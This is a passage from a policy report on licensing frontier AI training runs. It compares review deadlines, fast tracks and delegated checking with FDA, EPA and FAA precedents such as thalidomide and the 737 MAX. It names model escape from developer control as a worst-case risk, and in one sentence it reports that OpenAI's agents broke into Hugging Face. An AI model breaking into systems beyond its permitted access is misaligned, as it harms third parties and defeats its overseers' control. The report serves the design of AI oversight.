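A case from the autumn of 2026 shows the second arrangement. In September, reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. A letter AISI published that month said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

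Narayan's announcement didn't list every model, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more generally, so the length of the delay is uncertain. If the reports were right, British testers could not start until American officials had finished, at least for some models. These were reviews of finished models, but the same could happen with a training plan. A government that regards the plan as a national security secret may refuse to share it until its own agencies have read it. Two consecutive 12-week reviews would then take almost six months.

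Simultaneous reviews are faster, but the developer still waits for the slowest country. Suppose each government has an 80 percent chance of deciding within 60 days, and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all of them decide within 60 days would be about one in two with three governments and about one in three with five.

The countries could instead appoint one reviewer and vote on its advice, which is roughly how the European Union approves drugs. If the final step lasted as long as the European Commission's 67 days, the wait for a repeat applicant would more than double, even if no government asked any new questions. Joint reviews, in which countries examine the same file together, avoid some of this delay, though experience with reactors suggests that they save more effort than time.

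## What happens when a reviewer must decide by a fixed date?

A deadline changes behaviour only if somebody loses something when it is missed. The legal rule for a missed deadline determines who loses and how much.

### Four rules for a missed date

If a reviewer misses a target date, the application stays open. The FDA's drug review periods work this way, and in 2008 the agency described them as guidelines that its managers could miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that the FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in user fees if it missed too many target dates. Once a drug had missed its date, it could no longer count towards the yearly goal, so the agency had much less reason to hurry. As a partial remedy,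 former FDA official Bruce Burlington suggested in Pink Sheet's *FDA Communication On Missed Deadlines Can Help Avoid Drug Review Limbo* that the agency give the company a new date whenever it misses one.

If a deadline is enforceable in court, the applicant can ask a judge to order a decision. The judge normally won't dictate the outcome, so a reviewer who still has doubts can refuse the application. If the review was meant to last a few weeks, suing could easily take longer than waiting. A developer that expects to apply again next year also has reason not to antagonise the agency. An enforceable deadline is more useful against a regulator that leaves applications untouched for many months.

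Under deemed approval, an application is approved if the reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline. A reviewer who still has questions as the date approaches therefore has to refuse, declare the application incomplete, or persuade the applicant to allow more time. The FDA's 30-day rule for starting human trials works this way.

Under deemed refusal, a missed deadline counts as a refusal, mainly so that the applicant can appeal. In England, a local council usually has eight weeks to decide on a planning application, or 13 for a large project. After that, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. The appeal body then has no reasons from the council to examine and may have to assess much of the application itself.

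| Rule | When the date passes | Likely response of a reviewer with doubts | Likely response of the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target date | The application stays open | Decide on time if money or reputation depends on it | Answer quickly, then wait |
| Deadline enforceable in court | A judge can order a decision | Refuse, or document why the work is unfinished | Threaten to sue, but seldom do it |
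| Deemed approval | The applicant may go ahead | Refuse, reject the file as incomplete, or ask for more time | Give reviewers no more than they need to avoid a refusal |
| Deemed refusal | The applicant may appeal | Let the date pass | File a full application and answer quickly |

### How thalidomide stayed off the American market

The 1938 drug law had a deemed-approval rule, under which a company's application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA acted first. The agency could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day by writing to the company, but it could formally refuse an application only after notice and a hearing.

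In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, thought the evidence of safety was poor. In November, shortly before the 60-day review period ended, Kelsey told Merrell that its application was incomplete. When the company sent more data, a new 60-day period began, and Kelsey again found the evidence insufficient.

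This went on for more than a year. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time, and she asked Merrell to explain it. In May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors. In November a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it in Germany. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962.

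The FDA never formally refused Merrell's application, although *Certified Safe* describes Kelsey as having rejected it. She kept a 60-day review open for about 18 months by repeatedly finding the file incomplete. If she had done nothing in the autumn of 1960, Merrell could have started selling the drug that November.

People cite the case both for and against deadlines. The 60-day limit did not force a bad approval, because the law gave the reviewer a way around it. But the result depended on the reviewer, a new employee, being willing to use that option repeatedly while the company complained to her bosses. If she had given up, the drug would have gone through without a decision.

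Kelsey also had no evidence of birth defects when she first objected. The delay helped because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide, and news of the harm arrived while she waited. A pause before a frontier training run might produce much less information, since nobody elsewhere would be using the model. Reviewers could learn more about its predecessors, but otherwise they would have to rely on their own tests and questions.

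FDA approval was also required only for sales. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, which the law then allowed with little supervision. *Certified Safe* attributes abnormalities in 17 American births to the drug.

### From default entry to a required finding

US chemicals law had a similar default for forty years. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The agency could extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause. If it took no action in that time, the company could start production.

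Companies didn't have to test a new chemical before notifying the EPA about it. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA generally couldn't demand tests without some evidence that the chemical might be risky or that people would be heavily exposed to it, and tests were the obvious way to get evidence of risk. By the time of the report, the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted. Many of the others were probably harmless, but the EPA didn't have to reach a conclusion about any of them.

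Congress changed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before the company can begin production. If the agency concludes that the chemical is not likely to pose an unreasonable risk, production can start. If it lacks the information to judge, it has to restrict the chemical by order until it knows more. The review period is still 90 days. If the EPA misses that deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee but must still finish the review.

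The GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that the EPA typically completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within the 90-day deadline between 2017 and 2022, and attributes part of the problem to poor workforce planning. Congress had made each review more demanding without ensuring that the agency had enough staff.

The missed deadlines don't show how much slower the EPA's work became. Under the old law, outsiders couldn't tell an unfinished review from a quick approval, because the company could start production either way. After 2016, an unfinished review counted as late. An AI office with deemed approval could likewise report an excellent record on deadlines while hardly reading some of the applications.

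Applicants sometimes agree to a longer wait because they expect something worse if they insist on the deadline. Companies can ask the EPA to suspend its 90-day deadline, and may do so to avoid an unfavourable order. The practice is especially well established in US merger control, where companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials still have questions near the end, the buyer can withdraw the notice once and refile it within two business days without paying another fee. This gives officials another 30 days and may spare the companies a formal demand for documents that could take months to answer.

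A developer seeking a training licence might accept the same bargain. If the office counted each filing as a separate review, a 60-day review that the developer restarted once could take almost four months and still appear in the statistics as two reviews completed on time. The office should therefore measure review time from the first filing.

### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Deadlines affect when reviewers decide. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved, adjusting for changes in staff numbers and for differences between the largest companies. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the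 eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

In 1997, Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs from 12 months to 10, which in effect provided a second test. Approvals had bunched in the twelfth month, and after the change they bunched in the tenth. The deadline almost certainly caused this shift, since it is hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would explain it.

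It is much harder to show that these approvals were worse. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published the first numbers with two Harvard colleagues in March 2008. According to Harvard News Office (2008), they found that drugs approved right before the deadline were more likely to have problems later, including safety withdrawals and label changes.

The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency couldn't reproduce the figures. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times would be a small and perhaps unusual comparison group. But Carpenter's revised figures put only 88 of 314 drugs near the deadline, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

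Carpenter published the revision that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and said many were also missing from the FDA's records. The figures below give the share of drugs that later received such a warning or left the market for safety reasons. The last row comes from Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

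| Version of the data | Approved just before the deadline | Other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected data for 1993–2005, July 2008 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Data extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The gap remained after the corrections, but the ratio fell by more than half. The corrected percentages are also based on few cases, about 13 of 88 drugs (15 percent) and about 11 of 226 (5 percent), so a handful of missed warnings could noticeably change the result.

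The 2012 paper was more careful. It covered 337 drugs and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treated, whether it had priority, how many drugs for the same disease already existed, and how many drugs the company had brought through the FDA before. For drugs approved near the deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. Makers more often stopped selling some form of these drugs too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

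Another FDA team, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the 2012 paper too. *Time Enough for Safety* argues that it left out obvious explanatory factors and contained clear data errors. When the team corrected the data and added the missing factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer, but the criticism can't be dismissed for that reason, because Carpenter had already conceded some errors in the earlier data.

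The main difficulty is that the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Reviewers may take longer over an application because something in it worries them, and such a drug might have safety problems whenever they approved it. Carpenter and colleagues could adjust for the disease and the company, but not for everything the reviewers had noticed. Rare side effects are also more likely to show up in a widely used drug, whatever its approval date.

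Even if the link is causal, the FDA may still have been right to approve these drugs. Evidence from its advisory committees led Carpenter and colleagues to suspect that deadlines left too little time at the end of reviews for work on labels and risk-management plans. A black-box warning added later may mean that the approval was sound but the original label was too weak. The equivalent in AI licensing would be a licence with badly drafted conditions, such as a vague rule for when to stop the training run.

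The studies also omit drugs that the FDA turned down, partly because records are incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues think rejecting a drug before the deadline poses much less risk to the agency's reputation, because it mostly sends the work back to the company. Some of the harm from a deadline may therefore come from hasty refusals, which nobody has counted.

### Rushing without a deadline

Reviewers seem to rush even without a legal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Cohen, Gurun and Li studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of them, more than twice what an even spread across the months would give. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before each country's main holidays.

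Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those reviewed fastest. Cohen and colleagues found no quota or budget rule that would explain the timing. They suggest that officials like to finish pending applications before a natural break in the calendar, and review the remaining ones less strictly.

This is somewhat better evidence about cause than the FDA studies, because holidays have nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is and fall at different times in different countries. It still isn't an experiment, since officials choose which files to finish before the break and companies may time their applications around it.

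Removing deadlines wouldn't remove the rush, because an AI office would still have holidays and annual reports. Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies: requiring a regulator to spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or having it put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before final approval. The first would take little effort for an AI office, which could set each decision date when it accepts an application so that several don't fall in the same week. For the second, the office could re-examine a hurried approval during the early weeks of the training run, before the model was very capable.

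### The case for having a deadline

As critics of the FDA argued in the drug-lag debate, reviewers get more blame for bad approvals than for delay. A deadline makes delay visible too. Carpenter and colleagues describe how an agency can then have more reason to avoid lateness than to avoid a poor decision, because a budget cut for lateness is quick and certain, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

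In Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008), Carpenter says that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better than FDA deadlines do, but he did not want to abolish the deadlines.

In the United States, free-speech law may also require a deadline. Courts are suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a licence to release an AI model as an administrative prior restraint, if they decide that the Constitution protects AI models or their outputs at all. Such a scheme could survive, but it would need four safeguards:

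- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- access to a court;
- a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

The requirement of promptness comes from a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship in Maryland. The Court held that a censor had to license a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. A 1990 case from Dallas is closer to the problem of clock stops. The police chief had 30 days to decide on a licence for an adult business, but couldn't grant it until other officials had inspected the premises, and they had no time limit. The Court found that the city had not effectively limited the wait. An AI law with a 60-day review clock and an open-ended completeness check would have the same defect.

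The argument is weaker for a licence to train than for a licence to publish. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and a training run that nobody outside the company can see is very different from a film. Courts also do not require the procedural safeguards when a rule regulates the time, place or manner of speech without regard to its content. A limit based on computing power might qualify, but a review of whether a model could explain how to make a bioweapon might not. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

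Prompt decisions don't require deemed approval. A regulator can refuse quickly, provided that it gives reasons and the developer can go to court. Deemed refusal, in which the regulator's silence counts as a refusal, is harder to defend because the developer loses without the government having justified anything. Other administrative law supports this objection, since it requires agencies to explain their decisions and base them on evidence.

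### When one wrong approval can't be undone

Deemed approval works tolerably well when mistakes are small or easy to reverse. If a council misses its deadline for deciding on a garden shed and the shed turns out too tall, the council can perhaps require the owner to lower it. The worst outcomes of a frontier training run include theft of the model and its escape from the developer's control, and a later order would not reverse either of them.

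The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the share of overdue applications that the office would refuse if it finished its work, H the average harm from letting one of those runs start, and C the cost of making one developer wait until the office has finished. Deemed approval does less damage than waiting only if

p × H < C.

If one overdue application in 50 deserves refusal, deemed approval makes sense only when the harm from a wrong approval is less than 50 times the harm from the extra wait. That could be true of a modest extension to a well-understood model, but it is unlikely to be true of a run that might produce a model capable of helping to kill large numbers of people.

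The share of applications that deserve refusal, p, will also be higher among overdue applications than among all applications, because difficult cases take longer. Suppose an office receives 100 applications, of which five deserve refusal and ten run past the deadline. If three of the five are among those ten, p is 30 percent among overdue applications, compared with 5 percent overall, and deemed approval lets those three through. Without clock stops, an applicant with something to hide could make this worse by sending long, confusing answers near the deadline.

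OpenAI's blueprint contains a rule of this kind for releasing a model. Khan criticizes the rule but accepts that it serves a legitimate purpose, since it prevents a single government office from blocking a company's release to the public. The same concern applies to training, because under deemed refusal an official who dislikes a company could block it by not acting on its application.

A training run has one advantage over a drug or a chemical, in that it takes months and the regulator can stop it. A law could therefore limit deemed approval to the first part of a run. The developer would start training at the deadline, and the office would have to finish its review before the run reached an agreed amount of computation. This would remove much of the cost of a late decision while the model was still fairly weak. It would work only if the data centre's security had already passed inspection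 and officials were prepared to stop a run on which the developer had spent a lot of money.

### Escalation, refunds and extensions

A law can also put pressure on the reviewer without granting permission by default. Under automatic escalation, for example, a file that is unfinished at the deadline goes to the head of the agency with a note on what remains to be done. This makes one named person responsible for further delay, and that person can move staff or settle a disagreement. Escalation would have suited the Kemmerer reactor review, which originally allowed a long time for sign-off. It would help much less if the reviewers needed another test result, which the head of the agency can't supply. An agency head who is a political appointee might also approve the training run just to get rid of the problem.

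A fee refund is easy to administer but puts little pressure on the reviewer. The EPA missed most of its deadlines despite its refund rule. Under the schedule it adopted in 2018, most companies paid $16,000 for review of a new chemical, an amount that a developer with thousands of idle chips would barely notice. If the fee were large enough to matter, refunds would take money from an office that was probably late because it had too few staff. Carpenter and colleagues make the same objection to cutting a slow agency's budget.

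Allowing a single extension looks better suited to training licences. The reviewer could extend the deadline once, by a fixed period, but only after telling the developer in writing which question remained open, what evidence would settle it, and when the decision would come. A reviewer in Kelsey's position could then ask for missing data without having to pretend that each reply was a new application. The developer would know what to work on and could plan around the new date.

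Extensions tend to become routine, so the office should publish how often it uses them and why. The law must also specify what happens when an extension runs out, because otherwise the new deadline is only a target. It could require the head of the agency to approve or refuse within a few days, with reasons, and allow the developer to ask a court to order a decision if none came. The training run could not start while the decision was pending. The reviewer might still refuse because the evidence was insufficient, but would have to say so openly and defend the refusal, which neither deemed approval nor deemed refusal requires.

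## Can fast tracks shorten review without weakening it?

A fast track is a shorter review for applications that meet stated conditions. It can change an application's place in the queue, when the applicant submits evidence, how much evidence the regulator requires, or who checks it.

Moving an application up the queue or reading parts of it early does not lower the standard of evidence, because reviewers still see the whole file and apply the usual test. Requiring less evidence openly lowers the standard. Having someone else do the checking keeps the written standard, but the new checker may be less thorough or have a stake in the result.

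### Moving up the queue

Under priority review, the FDA gives a company its answer about four months sooner than under standard review, but the drug still has to meet the same requirements for approval. Congress also uses priority review vouchers to reward companies that develop drugs for tropical or rare childhood diseases. *The EMA as a potential driver of competitiveness of orphan medicines* explains that a company can transfer its voucher to another company, which then gets priority review for a drug that would not otherwise qualify.

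Unless the agency adds staff, a fast track makes other applicants wait longer. Suppose one team has three applications waiting and each takes 6 weeks to review. If the last one moves to the front, its developer waits 6 weeks instead of 18, but the other two each wait 6 weeks longer, so the total wait is unchanged.

A fast lane works better for applications that need little review. If the third application takes only two weeks, putting it first cuts the average time to a decision from almost 11 weeks to 8, and the other two developers each wait only two weeks longer. An AI office could therefore justify a fast lane for simple training runs without claiming that they matter more than others.

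### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, under which it promised to cut review from 10–12 months to one or two after a company's final submission. Companies could qualify by serving national priorities such as affordability and domestic manufacturing, as well as by treating a serious disease.

Part of the time saved came from starting early. Companies had to send in their manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the final application, so reviewers could begin work before the advertised period started.

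BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that the first four approvals came within two months. The best-documented case is Foundayo, Eli Lilly's obesity pill, which the FDA approved on 1 April 2026. The agency's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* says approval came 50 days after filing and that the normal target date was 20 January 2027. If that target was set at the usual 12 months from receipt, the application arrived around 20 January 2026 and Lilly waited about ten weeks.

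The consumer group CSPI (2026) calculated an average of 102 days for the first seven approvals, but it had to count from the award of the voucher because the FDA hadn't published all the filing dates. The figures range from 3 to 189 days, and a voucher awarded three days before approval can't have saved much time. The early results are also a poor guide to ordinary drugs, because FDA staff chose some of the first drugs for being quick to vet.

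By January 2026 the FDA had pushed back its target dates for four voucher drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA Delays Decision for Lilly’s Obesity Pill Orforglipron, Other Priority Voucher Awardees*. It extended its review of one of them, the diabetes drug Tzield, by more than a month after reports of two seizures, a blood clot and a death. It later rejected another, bitopertin. Reviewers could evidently still delay or reject a drug, at least in some cases.

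Other reports are more worrying. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press story based on accounts from seven current or recent staff members, reports that the FDA cut the 60-day completeness check for Lilly's pill to two weeks. When reviewers raised gaps in the chemistry data, a senior official told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." Two top officials declined to sign approvals under the scheme because they doubted its legality. The story also reports that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote, but the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says the usual drug centres made the decisions to the usual standards.

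Richard Pazdur, the FDA's former cancer chief, said the voucher scheme had breached the barrier between political appointees and drug reviews (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). Sanofi reportedly asked to take Tzield out of the scheme after a former acting head of the drug centre interfered in the drug's review. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reports that a memo from the current acting head confirmed the interference.

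By November 2026, 12 of the 22 voucher drugs had won approval, but the scheme seemed to be ending. Reuters' sources said companies could still apply for vouchers, but their applications were not advancing. An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that work on the pilot was continuing (*FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*).

It is too early to know whether the faster reviews missed safety problems, since the first approval came only in December 2025. CSPI cites an older study in which drugs from the FDA's expedited programmes had a 38 percent higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. That study included drugs approved on weaker evidence, so it can't isolate the effect of speed.

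The vouchers moved files up the queue and also shortened the review itself, at a drug centre that had lost a fifth of its staff in a year. CSPI cites reports that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch 2026, *DIA*). An AI office could copy the early submission of evidence without copying the two-month target.

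### Submitting evidence early

The FDA has longer experience of early submission with cancer drugs. Under its Real-Time Oncology Review, which began in 2018, a company sends the main trial results before it has assembled the full application. In one of the first cases, reviewers had already read much of the evidence when the company completed its submission for a new use of the breast cancer drug Kisqali, and the agency approved it less than a month later.

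American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* describes two older forms of early engagement, the FDA's Fast Track and Breakthrough Therapy programmes, as mostly giving companies more meetings and letting them submit applications in instalments. An AI developer could likewise share results from its small trial runs with the regulator as each one finished, and invite security inspectors before settling the model's design.

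For a new applicant, this might take most of the completeness check and half the work on the capability forecast off the critical path, cutting the estimated 12 to 19 weeks to roughly 8 to 14. The reviewers would still do at least as much work, and some of it would be wasted whenever the developer changed its plan. They might also become reluctant to refuse a plan they had helped shape, so someone who had not advised the developer should take part in the final decision.

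Project Orbis extends an early start to regulators in several countries. Since 2019 the FDA has shared cancer drug applications with partners including Australia, Canada, Switzerland and Britain, which review them at about the same time. The regulators discuss the evidence but make their own decisions. De Claro and colleagues (2020) report in *Project Orbis* that in the first year the partners typically received an application less than a month after the FDA did. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months elsewhere.

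Much of that speed probably came from the choice of drugs. CSPI's table lists two voucher drugs, Hernexeos and Tecvayli, that were also in Project Orbis, Real-Time Oncology Review and priority review, so it is hard to tell which programme saved the time. The clearest benefit of Orbis is that patients in smaller countries don't have to wait months for the company to apply there. Governments that wanted to review a training plan at the same time would first need an agreement to share confidential files, as the Orbis partners have.

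### Accepting less evidence

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company has to run further trials to confirm the benefit.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. The FDA converted 29 of them to regular approval, companies withdrew ten, and seven remained unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA therefore converted at least nine without such proof, usually by accepting another measure of the disease's progress.

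Some drugs are sold for years before a trial shows whether they work. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the approval lasted until 2023. Patients with a fatal illness may reasonably accept this kind of uncertainty, but a stolen or escaped AI model could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

If a training licence leaves some questions until the run is under way, it should expire at an agreed amount of computation unless reviewers have received satisfactory answers by then. Makena's approval had no such limit and continued until the FDA withdrew it.

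### Letting someone else check

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft makers' employees to check designs on its behalf. It has too few engineers to examine everything, and the companies' engineers often know the aircraft best. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

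Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012 and got it in 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both MAX crashes, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know how much MCAS's role had grown, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them.

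*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents a US House committee's investigation of the aircraft's crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, the flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegating the FAA's work to company employees.

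The failure suggests that a regulator should review new and safety-critical features itself and delegate familiar ones, though companies may still be able to check some of their own work. This division is hard to apply to frontier AI, where new abilities are usually the purpose of the training run.

Recent AI proposals would mostly use outside firms instead of the developer's employees. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft bill in which licensed auditors would review whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and whether their precautions are adequate. An outside firm is more independent than an employee, but it may still go easy on a developer that can replace it. To partly address this, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government accredit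 the firms and assign some of the audits itself. In the final phase, the government would assign one firm to each area of risk.

Certified assessment firms would not save much time at first. An annotated critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the United States doesn't yet have a set of certified assessors and will need several years to build one.

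### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers another way to avoid repeated reviews. Software that finds tumours in scans may improve if its maker retrains it on images from more hospitals, but each significant change could need a new submission to the FDA. A December 2022 law lets the maker instead ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

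The plan has to describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will develop and test them. The company might, for example, promise to release a retrained version only if it still finds at least 95 percent of tumours in a fixed set of test images. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another FDA review. Using the software for a different disease would fall outside the plan.

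A training licence could work in much the same way. The office would review a range of runs once, and the developer would then give notice of each run within that range, say ten working days ahead. The notice would include a forecast and a list of changes since the original review. The table outlines possible terms.

| | Notice is enough | A new application is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP per model, including earlier training | Anything above that |
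| Methods | The reviewed architecture and kinds of reinforcement-learning task | A new architecture, or new tasks such as breaking into networks |
| Security | Inspected data centres with the agreed isolation | A new site or looser isolation |
| Abilities | Forecasts and test scores within the agreed range | A higher forecast, or a dangerous ability that the reviewed models lacked |
| Time | Within 12 months of the licence | After 12 months |

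If a model performed better than the agreed range during training, the developer would have to pause the run until reviewers had looked at it. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill has a comparable rule for less powerful systems, which developers would have to test monthly. thezvi reports that training would have to stop if a system scored 80 percent on any of several listed tests, because it would then move into the category that needs permits.

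A limit on computation isn't enough on its own. *Certified Safe* describes algorithms as improving roughly fourfold a year, about as fast as training computation has grown. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP could produce what took 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. The 12-month expiry would keep the range from becoming too permissive.

Small changes can also add up. If the developer compared each run only with the previous one, ten modest changes could produce a run very different from the plan that officials reviewed. Notices should therefore compare each run with the original application and go to the people who reviewed it. Otherwise, those reviewers might know as little about the changes as the FAA's training specialists knew about MCAS.

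The biggest benefit might be a shorter queue, which would also help developers whose own runs needed a full review. In the earlier example, a team that could complete 12 reviews a year and received ten full applications a year took an average of six months to reach a decision. If five of those applications became notices that took almost no time to check, the average would fall to less than two months.

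### Intended use or capability?

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) would create a fast track for specialised systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the application form would be less than two pages long. Eligible systems include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Ordinary applications would go to a randomly chosen panel of three judges, who would have 60 days to decide.

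thezvi objects that eligibility should depend mainly on what a system can do, whatever its developer plans to use it for. A system built for a harmless purpose might have other abilities, and officials would need some way of knowing that nobody would use them. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill whom thezvi quotes, gives the example of a model trained to predict supply and demand. To do that really well, it might have to learn to forecast a large part of what happens in the world.

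A test of intended use, however, is quicker to apply than a test of capability. Before training, a model's capability can only be forecast, and a forecast that reviewers can trust takes more than two pages. A test of intended use also suits some cases. thezvi accepts that a company adapting an existing model for its recommendation engine probably shouldn't face a long review.

A short form could avoid much of the problem by requiring facts that officials can check. A run might qualify if it starts from a model the office has already reviewed, adds little computation, and doesn't train the model on dangerous tasks. The developer's stated purpose could help explain the plan but wouldn't be enough to qualify the run.

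### Do trusted developers deserve faster review?

Reviewers can tell from a developer's record whether its forecasts were accurate, whether it reported problems promptly and whether it kept to its security plan. A good record can justify a shorter completeness check and a shorter inspection of a data centre that inspectors already know.

The record is a much weaker guide to what a new model will do. Even if every run carried the same risk, ten runs without a serious accident would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with up to about a one-in-four chance of a serious accident in the next. Frontier runs also differ from one another because each aims for abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI was among the world's most experienced developers when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

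The most trusted developers also tend to train the most capable models, so a general fast track for them would give the shortest reviews to the runs whose risks are least understood. A safer fast track would shorten only the parts of a review where the developer's record is relevant. An established developer might skip most of a security inspection but still get a full review of any forecast that went beyond its previous models.

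### Favouritism

Rewarding a good record favours companies that already have one. The 2024 bill would go further by scoring applicants on their reputation as well as their demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities. thezvi worries that officials could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or refuse Elon Musk a permit.

The drug vouchers give some grounds for that worry. CSPI found that ten of the 22 were for products from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and could find no stated reason for 13. Three vouchers for psychedelic drugs came six days after President Trump ordered the FDA to issue some. FDA reviewers learned from one drug company that it had been offered a voucher. Rival companies couldn't know what they had to do to qualify, though none of this shows that the drugs were unsafe.

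There is a serious argument for some discretion. As thezvi points out, if officials may not consider whether a developer is trustworthy, the rules have to be strict enough for one that will exploit every gap, and everyone else has to meet them too. A repeat applicant's file also takes less time to check, and prolonging its review for the sake of equality would use up reviewers' time that a newcomer might need.

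The office could limit favouritism by considering only measurable evidence, such as the accuracy of past forecasts and the results of inspections, rather than general reputation. Newcomers could build a record by submitting forecasts for runs below the compute threshold, which don't need a licence, and letting the office compare the forecasts with the results. CSPI wants the FDA to publish every voucher with its justification and the time from filing to approval. An AI office could publish the same information about its fast track while keeping the training plans secret.

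## What does a month of delay cost, and who pays?

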